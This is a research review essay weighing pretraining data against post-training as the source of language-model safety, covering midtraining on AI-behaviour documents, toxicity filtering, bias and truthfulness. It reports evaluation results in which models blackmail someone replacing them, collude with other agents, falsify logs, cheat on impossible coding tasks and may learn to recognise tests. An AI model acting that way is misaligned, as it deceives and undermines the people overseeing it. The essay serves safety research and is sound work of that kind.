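Maini and colleagues also want models to learn about harmful subjects, but only from rewritten pages and explained refusals. Their work suggests an objection to keeping raw abuse in the corpus, since perhaps it just teaches models bad habits and the benefit comes from harmful material presented with context. They found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more than one trained on everything, but the large improvements came from text that discusses harm responsibly.

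Context can't be the whole explanation for toxicity, because 4chan posts come without commentary and adding them to the pretraining data still made DPO much more effective. Context might still have worked better, since Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the same posts with explanations attached.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, found a way to keep the raw text while avoiding much of its main drawback, which is that models learn to generate similar text. They took a nearly finished version of Olmo-1B and replaced about 5 percent of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. In one version of their method, the model reads the toxic sentences but isn't trained to predict them. If an insult precedes a calm reply, the model learns to predict only the reply, and understanding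 the insult helps it do so. Another version trains the model to give the most toxic tokens a lower probability.

Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and wrote significantly less toxic text. The original model, which had trained on none of the Reddit documents, wrote the least. After instruction tuning, the two versions still offered the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences contributed to the improvement. A model apparently needs to read abuse to get better at recognising it but doesn't need to practise writing it, so developers don't have to choose between a model that recognises abuse poorly and one that produces it. However, Wang and colleagues measured recognition, not how easily post-training can change a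 model.

For harmful requests, the evidence leans more towards presenting harmful text with context. Lu and colleagues compared six final batches of pretraining text, and the one that protected refusals contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. A batch of prose about values and how AI should behave gave little or no protection. Worked examples of harm therefore seem more useful than principles alone. No batch contained the unsafe drafts without the critiques, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critiques were needed.

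Tice and colleagues found that their model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI also improved after post-training. They suggest combining the approaches by adding accounts of well-behaved AI, putting context around existing discussions of misalignment, and filtering out only especially harmful material.

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment in a model much larger than Olmo-1B, and there are reasons to expect a different result. A larger model has more activations per token, so its representations of different concepts need to overlap less. It may learn a clear representation of toxicity from the small amount of toxic text that a filter misses.

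How much toxic text a model needs to see depends on whether the amount or the proportion matters. The models trained on the best proportion saw about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If the amount matters, a developer would need only that much, which is under 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and could easily get through a mediocre filter. If the proportion matters, the developer would have to keep nearly 600 billion tokens to get the same benefit. Friedrich and colleagues found that proportion mattered in image generators. With 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, 26.2 percent of outputs were unsafe when the set had 1 million images and 20.6 percent when it had 8 million. But they measured how often a model produces harmful output, and the amount of toxic text it needs to recognise harm might not depend on proportion in the same way.

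Keeping bad text should at least hurt the performance of larger models less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered web text. Small models did better with filtering, but sufficiently large models that trained for long enough reached a lower loss without it. They even benefited from documents with shuffled words. The researchers tested filters for language and quality, and measured prediction, not safety. Their result weakens the argument that developers must filter to get a capable model, but leaves open whether a large model trained on unfiltered text is easier to make safe.

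## The case that post-training decides how safe a model is

Proponents of the three views so far disagree about what belongs in the corpus, but they all expect the choice to affect the finished model. Sceptics accept that different text produces different base models, but argue that post-training overrides most of the difference because it comes later and deals directly with the behaviour that users see and researchers test.

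### Why later training might win

A story in which an AI reports a security flaw teaches a model only indirectly what to do when a user gives it access to a server. If a developer can have the model practise the right behaviour in post-training, with written examples or a scorer that recognises it, the story may add very little.

This argument doesn't require post-training to erase anything. Suppose a base model could become an assistant with either of two motives, A and B. Each post-training example multiplies the odds of A by a factor r, which is above 1 if the example fits A better and below 1 if it fits B better:

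odds of A after = odds of A before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Real training is messier, but the formula shows how a huge pretraining corpus could have little effect. If pretraining makes A 100 times as likely as B, and each post-training example favours B by a factor of 1.1, then 49 examples are enough to cancel the advantage. Examples that fit both motives equally well have an r of 1 and change nothing. So on the sceptical view, pretraining text should matter mainly where post-training doesn't favour either motive.

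In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that a little fine-tuning can change the opinions a model expresses. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

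Preference optimisation came after fine-tuning and usually changed these opinions very little. The better and worse replies in ordinary preference data tend to express the same values, so training on them gives the model little information about which values to express. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in values, preference optimisation did change the opinions. Later training therefore has to contain evidence about a behaviour to change it. The study covers opinions, not safety, and it didn't vary the pretraining data.

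Researchers at Google DeepMind tested much larger models. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them the usual supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. These models scored much like the released ones on unsafe replies, over-refusal, alignment dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. Sceptics can cite the result as a reason to work on fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributes compared with pretraining. It also counts against the idea that the last stage of training always decides how safe a model is.

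Sceptics can also point to the near-zero attack success rates that Maini and colleagues measured after safety post-training, with or without safety pretraining.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the gap between their models survived fine-tuning and DPO, but they used small models and did no reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI tried the Tice team's documents on a model the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025.

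The team made three versions of one pretrained model. They midtrained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI and the second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and left this step out for the third. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The three versions performed about equally well on tests of graduate-level science and competitive programming.

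| Kind of test | Good accounts of AI against bad ones | Either kind against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Good accounts clearly better | Good accounts better, bad accounts worse |
| Chat, seven tests | Similar on five, with one win each | Both as good or better on every test |
| Tasks for agents | No consistent winner | No significant difference on average |

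The multiple-choice results were in the order that Tice and colleagues would predict, although the differences were smaller than theirs and all three models scored much higher. A clear gap remained on these questions at the end of reasoning training, so the study's summary goes too far here in implying that such effects mostly vanish during that training.

The chat tests resembled the documents less. They included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to bring out deception, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail a person who is about to replace it. The model trained on accounts of AI behaving well did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on accounts of AI behaving badly did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The two models differed little on the other five tests.

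However, both sets of documents helped on some chat tests, with substantial gains on blackmail and on the well-being test. Some effect of midtraining therefore lasted through reinforcement learning, but it seems to have come more from familiarity with the subject than from examples of good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents about misalignment make such failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. This could also explain why the model that Tice and colleagues trained on accounts of AI behaving badly beat their standard model after post-training.

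The agent tests measured whether the models secretly broke rules and whether they cheated on programming problems that have no honest solution. The model with good accounts colluded with other agents and falsified logs the least of the three, but did worst on a task about checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all the tests were indistinguishable.

The sceptics' best evidence here is that scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though it rewarded only correct answers to technical problems. The researchers wrote that in the tests least like the documents, the effect of midtraining was "trumped by the effect of more RL".

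They call these early negative results and give several reasons why other documents might do better. They used only one kind of text, fictional scenarios, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Tice and colleagues used about 16 times as many in their main model. Adding the documents earlier might also have made their effects last longer. Documents about AI safety could also teach a model to recognise tests, in which case even its gains over the model without documents would partly overstate its safety.

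### A shipping clerk with two motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a task that let them control exactly what post-training reveals about the right motive. The model plays a clerk who assigns trading voyages to crews in an invented shipping region. The clerk's motive could be profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew, or following a charter that shares out the work and never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill, any specialty the voyage needs, and fewer than three voyages so far that week. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and three further criteria break ties.

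Suppose two crews qualify. One has had three voyages this year and asks for 900 coins, and the other has had nine and asks for 600. The first crew is the better choice under the charter, but hiring the second would be more profitable.

The largest model in the study was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. The team midtrained one copy on 190 million tokens that included memos, manuals and reports about clerks who follow the charter. Another copy saw similar material about clerks who maximise profit, and a control saw only unrelated text. Each copy was then trained on some ordinary chat data and 8,192 examples of the task. In the basic version, every example was ambiguous because the charter's choice was also the cheapest. The team then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the charter's crew.

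| Midtraining text | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 | 98 |
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 | 98 |
| Profit | 5 | 0 | 38 | 92 |

When the examples were ambiguous, the charter documents raised the rate from 37 to 90 percent. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 percent, only 8 points above the control. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised it to only 17 percent. In the last column, where every example followed the charter, the control did as well as the model with charter documents. Sceptics would expect this, because the documents add nothing once post-training fully demonstrates the behaviour.

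The documents were somewhat fragile, though less so than the figure of 2 percent makes them look. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the evidence that post-training gave about the right motive favoured profit. The team also tried a mixture in which a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit. By the odds formula, this evidence should have cancelled out and left midtraining to decide the motive, but most of midtraining's effect disappeared.

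The profit documents kept much more of their effect. When 2 percent of the examples favoured the charter, the model with profit documents still chose the charter's crew 39 points less often than the control, a slightly bigger difference than with ambiguous examples. This shows that a small share of contrary examples doesn't always cancel the documents' effect. However, Baines and colleagues saw this in only one case, and, like most of their results, it rests on a single training run.

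Post-training examples can't demonstrate everything, so the team also tested the two of the charter's seven clauses that the documents described but the examples left out. On these clauses, the charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B, a model about a quarter of the size. The first improvement is large, but a model that chooses correctly about half the time isn't reliable.

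Even that benefit depended partly on documents that resembled post-training. About half the documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest only described the practice. In a smaller Gemma model that had ambiguous examples, the full set raised charter-following from 22 to 65 percent, while the descriptions alone raised it to 37 percent. Text apparently shapes behaviour better when it shows somebody making a decision, which supports the sceptics' point about closeness to post-training.

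Another experiment used Python 4, an invented programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons and there is a third truth value called "Perhaps". The midtraining documents described eight rules that the team later tested, and the fine-tuning examples used four of them. After 1,024 examples, GLM-4.5-Air used those four more often, but its use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent, even though the examples never contradicted them. The model may have learned from about a thousand programs without those rules that Python 4 programs don't need them.

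Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents further. This experiment used a newer Gemma model and added the changes from midtraining to its finished chat version. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model with charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than the control, according to the main text, though the full results give 20. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Both motives earned the same reward in training, so the model may have settled on the easier rule.

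When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. GLM-4.5-Air also could describe the charter without reliably following it. The version that had seen 164 profit examples did as well on a charter quiz as the version that had not. The two were also about equally likely to recite the charter when asked how they would pick a crew, and to say they would put a fairness rule before a lower price. But the version without the profit examples followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the version with them 13 percent. A developer who tested them only by conversation would have missed the difference, so a model's ability to explain its principles is poor evidence that midtraining has worked.

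### Rewarding good behaviour directly

The sceptical view also needs evidence that post-training can produce broadly good behaviour without help from documents seen earlier in training. The best example is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), by another OpenAI team. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the ordinary data alone. They note that they hadn't used synthetic documents beforehand to bring out the traits.

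In one test conversation, a student had lost the measurements for a lab report due in 45 minutes. The ordinary model offered typical values labelled as illustrative. The model with trait training told the student not to invent numbers and suggested submitting an incomplete but honest report with a note to the teacher.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that the team hadn't used in training. Across all 53, its scores rose by an average of 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. Many of the tests were about deception and cheating, where documents about well-behaved AI had made little difference in OpenAI's earlier experiment.

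The effects of the training also carried over to other subjects. When the trait conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some unrelated to medicine. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14 to 40 percent. That is a big improvement, but the model still cheats more often than not, so the result doesn't show that post-training alone is enough.

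Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the subject matter alone was responsible by keeping the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, whereas the original rewards had improved results on seven. Evidently, a model can be trained on thousands of ethical dilemmas without behaving better if it isn't rewarded for better behavior.

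Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the ordinary model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But among replies in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, so an ability to spot artificial tests is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

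The experiment shows that post-training can have a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from documents. None of the models had both kinds of training, and a model that also had good documents might have scored higher or needed fewer trait conversations.

### Weaknesses in the sceptical case

The shipping task may understate what safety text can do. The team invented the region so that nothing the model had read would interfere. But advocates of safety pretraining expect it to work partly because honesty and harm appear throughout the corpus, so new text can build on much of what the model already knows. A rule about which crew has more recorded deferrals in the current quarter has no such connections. The conflict is also unusual, because a developer who writes documents about honesty will normally post-train for honesty too. Contrary examples are still a realistic danger, since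 reinforcement learning may reward a model for cheating if the scorer doesn't notice.

An experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary safety training, and its result is much more favorable to midtraining. Baines and colleagues repeated work in which Anthropic had reported large benefits from documents that explain a model's intended values. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on examples that followed those values. Then they replaced some of the examples with ones that violated the values, and measured how often the model took seriously harmful actions in simulated office scenarios.

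| Share of contrary examples | Harmful actions without midtraining | Harmful actions with midtraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% | 38 points |
| 2% | 65% | 31% | 34 points |

The contrary examples made both models much less safe, but the gap between them hardly shrank. Midtraining didn't protect the model from bad post-training, since its rate of harmful actions rose fivefold. It was still far safer than a model with only the same post-training, which is the comparison that matters for the main question. The result may differ from the shipping task because 98 percent of the examples here supported the documents, while the shipping examples neither supported nor contradicted them. At 20 percent contrary examples, the midtrained model was as bad as an ordinary chat model with neither treatment, though still better than the model with only the post-training.

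OpenAI's experiment left out safety training, so no floor effect could hide the documents' effect. But if the documents mainly help a model learn more from good examples, leaving out those examples removes most of the benefit. The chat results only partly fit this explanation, because both kinds of document helped on some tests without any safety training. They also don't show how the documents would have performed with the kind of post-training that developers actually use.

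Both midtraining experiments also tested only one kind of safety-focused pretraining, text that describes how an AI behaves. Neither used filtered web pages, harmfulness tags or the refusal dialogues of Maini and colleagues, which resemble what post-training teaches.

If later training overrides earlier training, the argument also applies to post-training, because a company that adapts a model trains it again afterward. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) compared two models that Anthropic had fine-tuned to behave better, one of them after midtraining on related documents. They then trained both on harmless material. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88 percent of its improvement and the midtrained one had lost 39 percent. If later training simply overrode earlier training, the losses should have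 been similar, though this was a single run.

Midtraining can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes documents designed to stop a model from generalising from unsafe behaviour in later training. It reports that, after fine-tuning that included risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21 percent of the time with the documents and 49 percent without them. On less similar questions, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. However, a method used entirely in post-training did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others. It tells the model to misbehave during fine-tuning so that it doesn't do so unprompted. A developer who controls the fine-tuning may therefore not need the documents, but one who releases a model for others to train can't rely on those people to use the post-training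 method.

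## Effects on toxicity, bias and truthfulness scores

Tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness are older than tests of agents and moral dilemmas, and much of the early case for changing pretraining data rests on them. Safety-focused data clearly makes base models less toxic. But few experiments gave models trained with and without this data the same post-training and then measured toxicity again, and the bias and truthfulness results below come only from base models.

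### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of using a toxicity classifier during pretraining. The best was conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, and the training software puts one of two markers in front of it, one meaning good and the other bad. The model then learns to predict the text as usual, markers included:

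loss = −log p(marker 1, sentence 1, marker 2, sentence 2, …)

Suppose a forum post reads "Thanks, that worked. You're still an idiot." The first sentence gets the good marker and the second gets the bad one. The model trains on both but learns to predict insults only after the bad marker. Whoever runs the finished model starts each text with the good marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

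The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Without a prompt, the standard model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model. Filtering out toxic documents also reduced toxicity substantially, but the filtered model was worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while the conditionally trained model did as well as the standard one. Another language model then generated ten rounds of prompts designed to provoke abusive text. The conditionally trained model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the standard one, although its score was still rising in the last round.

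To test whether fine-tuning could achieve the same, Korbak and colleagues switched standard models to labelled text for the last half or last tenth of training. Neither approach did as well as using labelled text throughout. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, the scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth.

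This is weaker evidence for starting early than it looks, because the model with labels throughout also saw two to ten times as much labelled text. The researchers conclude that alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback a model gets. They left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because their attempts at it weren't competitive, and they did not train any model with both labelled pretraining and later safety training. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so its errors favour the labelled models.

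### Filtering documents

Longpre and colleagues found the trade-off between writing and recognising toxic text by varying the strictness of their filters. The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the corpus and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. The smaller corpus can't fully explain this drop, because a filter for writing quality removed 27 percent and raised performance by 1.2 percent.

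The quality filter also made the models more toxic. Books may explain why, since they are well written but contain a lot of swearing and sex. The team's models wrote less toxic text when it removed books from another corpus, and more when it removed Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found a similar pattern by examining filtered text rather than training models. A filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia removed 15 percent of the sentences they studied, but left about nine in ten of those that toxicity filters had flagged. Filtering for quality therefore doesn't necessarily make a corpus safer.

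In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) addressed the main question more directly by testing filtered models with and without a second safeguard. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents above a certain toxicity score. The second safeguard was an output filter, which samples up to four continuations and returns the first one that a classifier rates as harmless, or the least toxic if none qualifies. The table gives the percentage of RealToxicityPrompts openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

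| Type of opening | Output filter | Standard pretraining | Strictest pretraining filter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | No | 87 | 41 | 46 points |
| Toxic | Yes | 31 | 8 | 23 points |
| Harmless | No | 44 | 17 | 27 points |
| Harmless | Yes | 5 | 1 | 4 points |

Adding an output filter to both models nearly closed the gap between them on harmless prompts and halved it on toxic ones. Like post-training, the filter is a safeguard applied after pretraining. If post-training has a similar effect, filtered pretraining would matter mainly when someone is trying to get the model to produce abuse.

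The strictest filter, however, discarded 78 percent of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text only about as well as one with under a third as many parameters. Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs. The ratings confirmed that the safeguards reduced toxicity, but once the safeguards were strong, most of the outputs that the classifier still scored as very toxic were false alarms. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". So when two models both score very low, a small gap between them may reflect the classifier's mistakes more than a difference in actual toxicity.

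### Penalising toxic tokens

Document filters are blunt, because most of a page that contains one insult is harmless. The method in *IF-GUIDE* picks out individual tokens instead. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. Each token gets a score:

score = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_token

Each g is a direction in which the model's parameters can move. Moving along g_toxic makes a set of known toxic sentences more likely, and moving along g_safe does the same for harmless ones. Training on the token moves the parameters along g_token. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training loss responds to different changes in the parameters. A high score means that learning to predict this token makes toxic text more likely without making harmless text much more likely. Without the subtraction, common words such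 as "the" would also score highly, because they occur in toxic and harmless sentences alike.

The team first tried deleting whole documents, using a simpler score without the subtraction. Deleting the highest-scoring tenth reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by a third but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. The team therefore kept the text and reversed the training signal for the worst 2 percent of tokens, so the model learned to make them less likely where they occur.

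The researchers then applied DPO to models with standard pretraining and to models trained with the penalty. This is the only toxicity experiment here that measures what safety-focused pretraining adds when both groups of models get the same preference training. The figures are percentages on the same RealToxicityPrompts measure as before.

| Model | Standard | Penalised | Gap | Standard, after DPO | Penalised, after DPO | Gap after DPO |
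|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 56.0 | 5.4 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 3.5 | 29.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 57.5 | 8.5 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 7.0 | 33.3 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 59.1 | 6.5 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 59.3 | 8.5 | 50.8 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 38.6 |

Between 58 and 76 percent of the gap remained after DPO. In the three Pythia models, the remaining share rose with model size because DPO improved the larger standard models less.

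The gap is large partly because the post-training was weak. After DPO, the standard models still produced toxic text for 33 to 48 percent of the openings, and better preference training would have left less room for a gap. The penalised models were also less capable. After DPO, the larger Pythia model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 46 percent of the time with the penalty and 54 percent without it. The known toxic sentences and the openings came from different parts of the same dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and the same classifier selected the sentences and scored the results. With a different classifier, trained to detect subtler hate, the larger Pythia model's gap before DPO was 33 points instead of 53.

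Measurements inside that model support the worry that post-training makes only shallow changes. The researchers took openings where the standard model was about to write a toxic word and estimated that word's probability at each layer. DPO changed the estimates only in the last three layers, lowering the final probability from 0.16 to 0.13. In the penalised model, the probability never exceeded 0.004.

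One of the team's own tests suggests that the penalised model does learn toxic concepts, although the team believes its method prevents this. The team found the direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text. Adding more of that direction had no effect, but subtracting it made the model write something toxic for every prompt. The model apparently represents toxicity and uses that representation to avoid it. This would fit the view of Li, Chen and colleagues that a model needs to know toxic text to avoid it, since the penalised model was trained on all the same abusive text as the standard one.

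The penalty worked almost as well when applied late, which is the most awkward result for advocates of early intervention. The team applied it to finished base models for up to 800 million further tokens. The share of prompts with toxic continuations fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, compared with 6.8 to 10.4 when the penalty was used from the start, and the models stayed almost as fluent. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, late labels did clearly worse than early ones. Perhaps a direct penalty needs fewer examples than a label, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

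### Judging the model's own continuations

Researchers at Meta moved part of post-training into pretraining with a method called Self-Improving Pretraining (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*). The training software cuts a document at some point and has the model write the next 128 tokens, usually 16 times. A second, post-trained model judges these attempts and the document's real continuation for safety and quality. DPO then makes the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. In some versions, another model also rewrites the real continuation to make it safe. Any unsafe text in the opening stays, so the model practises continuing it safely.

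In the main experiment, the team continued training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text chosen for being unsafe. The comparison model was trained on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. The team reports the share of outputs that a judge considered safe, and these figures are converted to unsafe rates in the table. One part of XSTest contains harmful questions, and the other contains questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

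| Test | Ordinary training | Self-Improving Pretraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 12.9% | 4.0% | 8.9 points |
| ToxiGen | 18.0% | 6.9% | 11.1 points |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 65.0% | 51.0% | 14.0 points |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 12.4% | 11.6% | 0.8 points |

Researchers normally use the harmless questions to detect over-refusal, but here the judge checked only whether the output was safe, so a refusal would have counted as a success. The improved model still gave unsafe answers to the harmful questions about half the time. It would need ordinary safety training before release, and the team didn't test how much of the gap would remain after that.

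Not all of the gain comes from the data, because the method includes DPO. Training on the rewritten continuations without a judge raised the average safety score from 75.5 to 86.5, while the full method reached 91.1. The rewritten text alone therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement. The judge mattered more for writing quality, which the rewrites hardly changed.

The experiments also show that a model can score well on safety while writing badly. One variant trained on its own unjudged output and collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, yet it had the best safety score in that set of experiments, 99.5. Another model, trained briefly from scratch, scored 85.2 against the original Llama model's 76.9, but its continuations were better than Llama's only about 1 percent of the time. When a safety-pretrained model gets a better toxicity score, it is therefore worth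 first checking the quality of its writing.

### Stereotypes

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* examines whether toxic text makes a model biased. It measures bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which both test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The models are very small, learn from about 100 million words, and fill in missing words instead of continuing a text.

Deleting the toxic sentences lowered bias, but deleting as many harmless ones did not. This control matters because more capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine models of this kind. Deleting text makes a model slightly less capable, which could lower its bias score without making it any fairer. But both deletions reduced capability by about the same amount, so the loss of capability doesn't explain the result.

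Rewriting the toxic sentences barely reduced bias, although it made the model slightly more capable. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.3 70B, which did the rewriting, introduced its own biases. I think a simpler explanation is that Llama had to preserve the meaning of each sentence, so the stereotypes remained in politer language. Maini and colleagues' rewrites, which did reduce compliance with harmful requests, also explained why the ideas were harmful.

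Two more direct interventions did reduce bias. In the first, the team added a copy of every sentence that mentioned gender, with the gender reversed. This enlarged the corpus by 59 percent and kept bias from growing during training, a result that held across four seeds. Adding the same number of random duplicates had only a small effect. In the second, a language model changed references to race and gender at random throughout the corpus, which lowered bias further and slightly improved ability. Balancing who appears in the text, as well as removing abuse, may therefore help reduce stereotypes.

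All these results are for base models that can't hold a conversation, and the report shows them in graphs without exact figures. The team also tested ways to reduce bias after pretraining, but only on models pretrained on ordinary data. The tests therefore don't show whether a cleaner corpus still helps once models trained on either kind of data have had this treatment.

### Text by and about minority groups

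A filter can lower a bias score while making the model worse for the people it was supposed to protect. The standard model of Welbl and colleagues, trained without filtering, predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English. This adds to an existing difference, since only 0.07 percent of the corpus was in African-American English to begin with.

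A model trained on little text about a group may produce few stereotypes about it, but also little other information. Tests such as CrowS-Pairs wouldn't detect this lack of information.

Relying on later methods instead of changing the corpus doesn't avoid the problem. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making a finished GPT-2 model less toxic, including fine-tuning it on harmless comments. Another method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text, doubled its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and raised it more than fourfold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Human raters also found that the treated models wrote worse continuations for tweets in African-American English, most often because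 they changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data of toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. Any method that uses such a classifier, at any stage, can inherit these errors.

More recent filters have similar faults. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. The classifier behind Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, removed 0.9 percent for women and 0.3 percent for men. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation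 among the Western women whose mentions were removed. Removals by a list of racist and misogynist terms are harder to defend, because "married to" was among the phrases that most often triggered it. The researchers trained no models, but removing a few percent of mentions would probably do far less damage than the filters of Welbl and colleagues, which discarded 15 to 78 percent of all documents.

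*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports much more dramatic numbers. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages show which filter flags which sentences, but because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how often filters remove mentions of transgender people from the web as a whole.

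The audit also covered three guardrails, language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On the same sentences, Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 percent of transgender mentions and 43.6 percent of cisgender ones. A model from the same family provides the verdicts in Safety Reflection Pretraining, so that method could teach a model to stop writing when transgender people come up, though nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

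Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. One such sentence was a film reviewer's description of a drag queen character based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, a developer should compare how well the model handles text about different groups before and after filtering, rather than rely on a toxicity score.

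### Truthfulness

There is much less evidence on truthfulness. Tan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using a version of their method that rewards accuracy. A judge compares each continuation the model writes with the document's real one and gives it 1 point if it contains no invented facts, half a point if it might, and nothing if it clearly does. These points are added to a quality score.

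On TruthfulQA, the model picked the one true answer to a question 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for the model with ordinary continued training. On a second version of the test, which measures how much probability a model gives to all the true answers together, the scores were 42.5 and 35.5 percent. With 817 questions, the first difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. The model also improved on the team's other factuality tests, but TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions are better evidence because they need no judge, while the other tests were scored by the same kind of judge model used in training.

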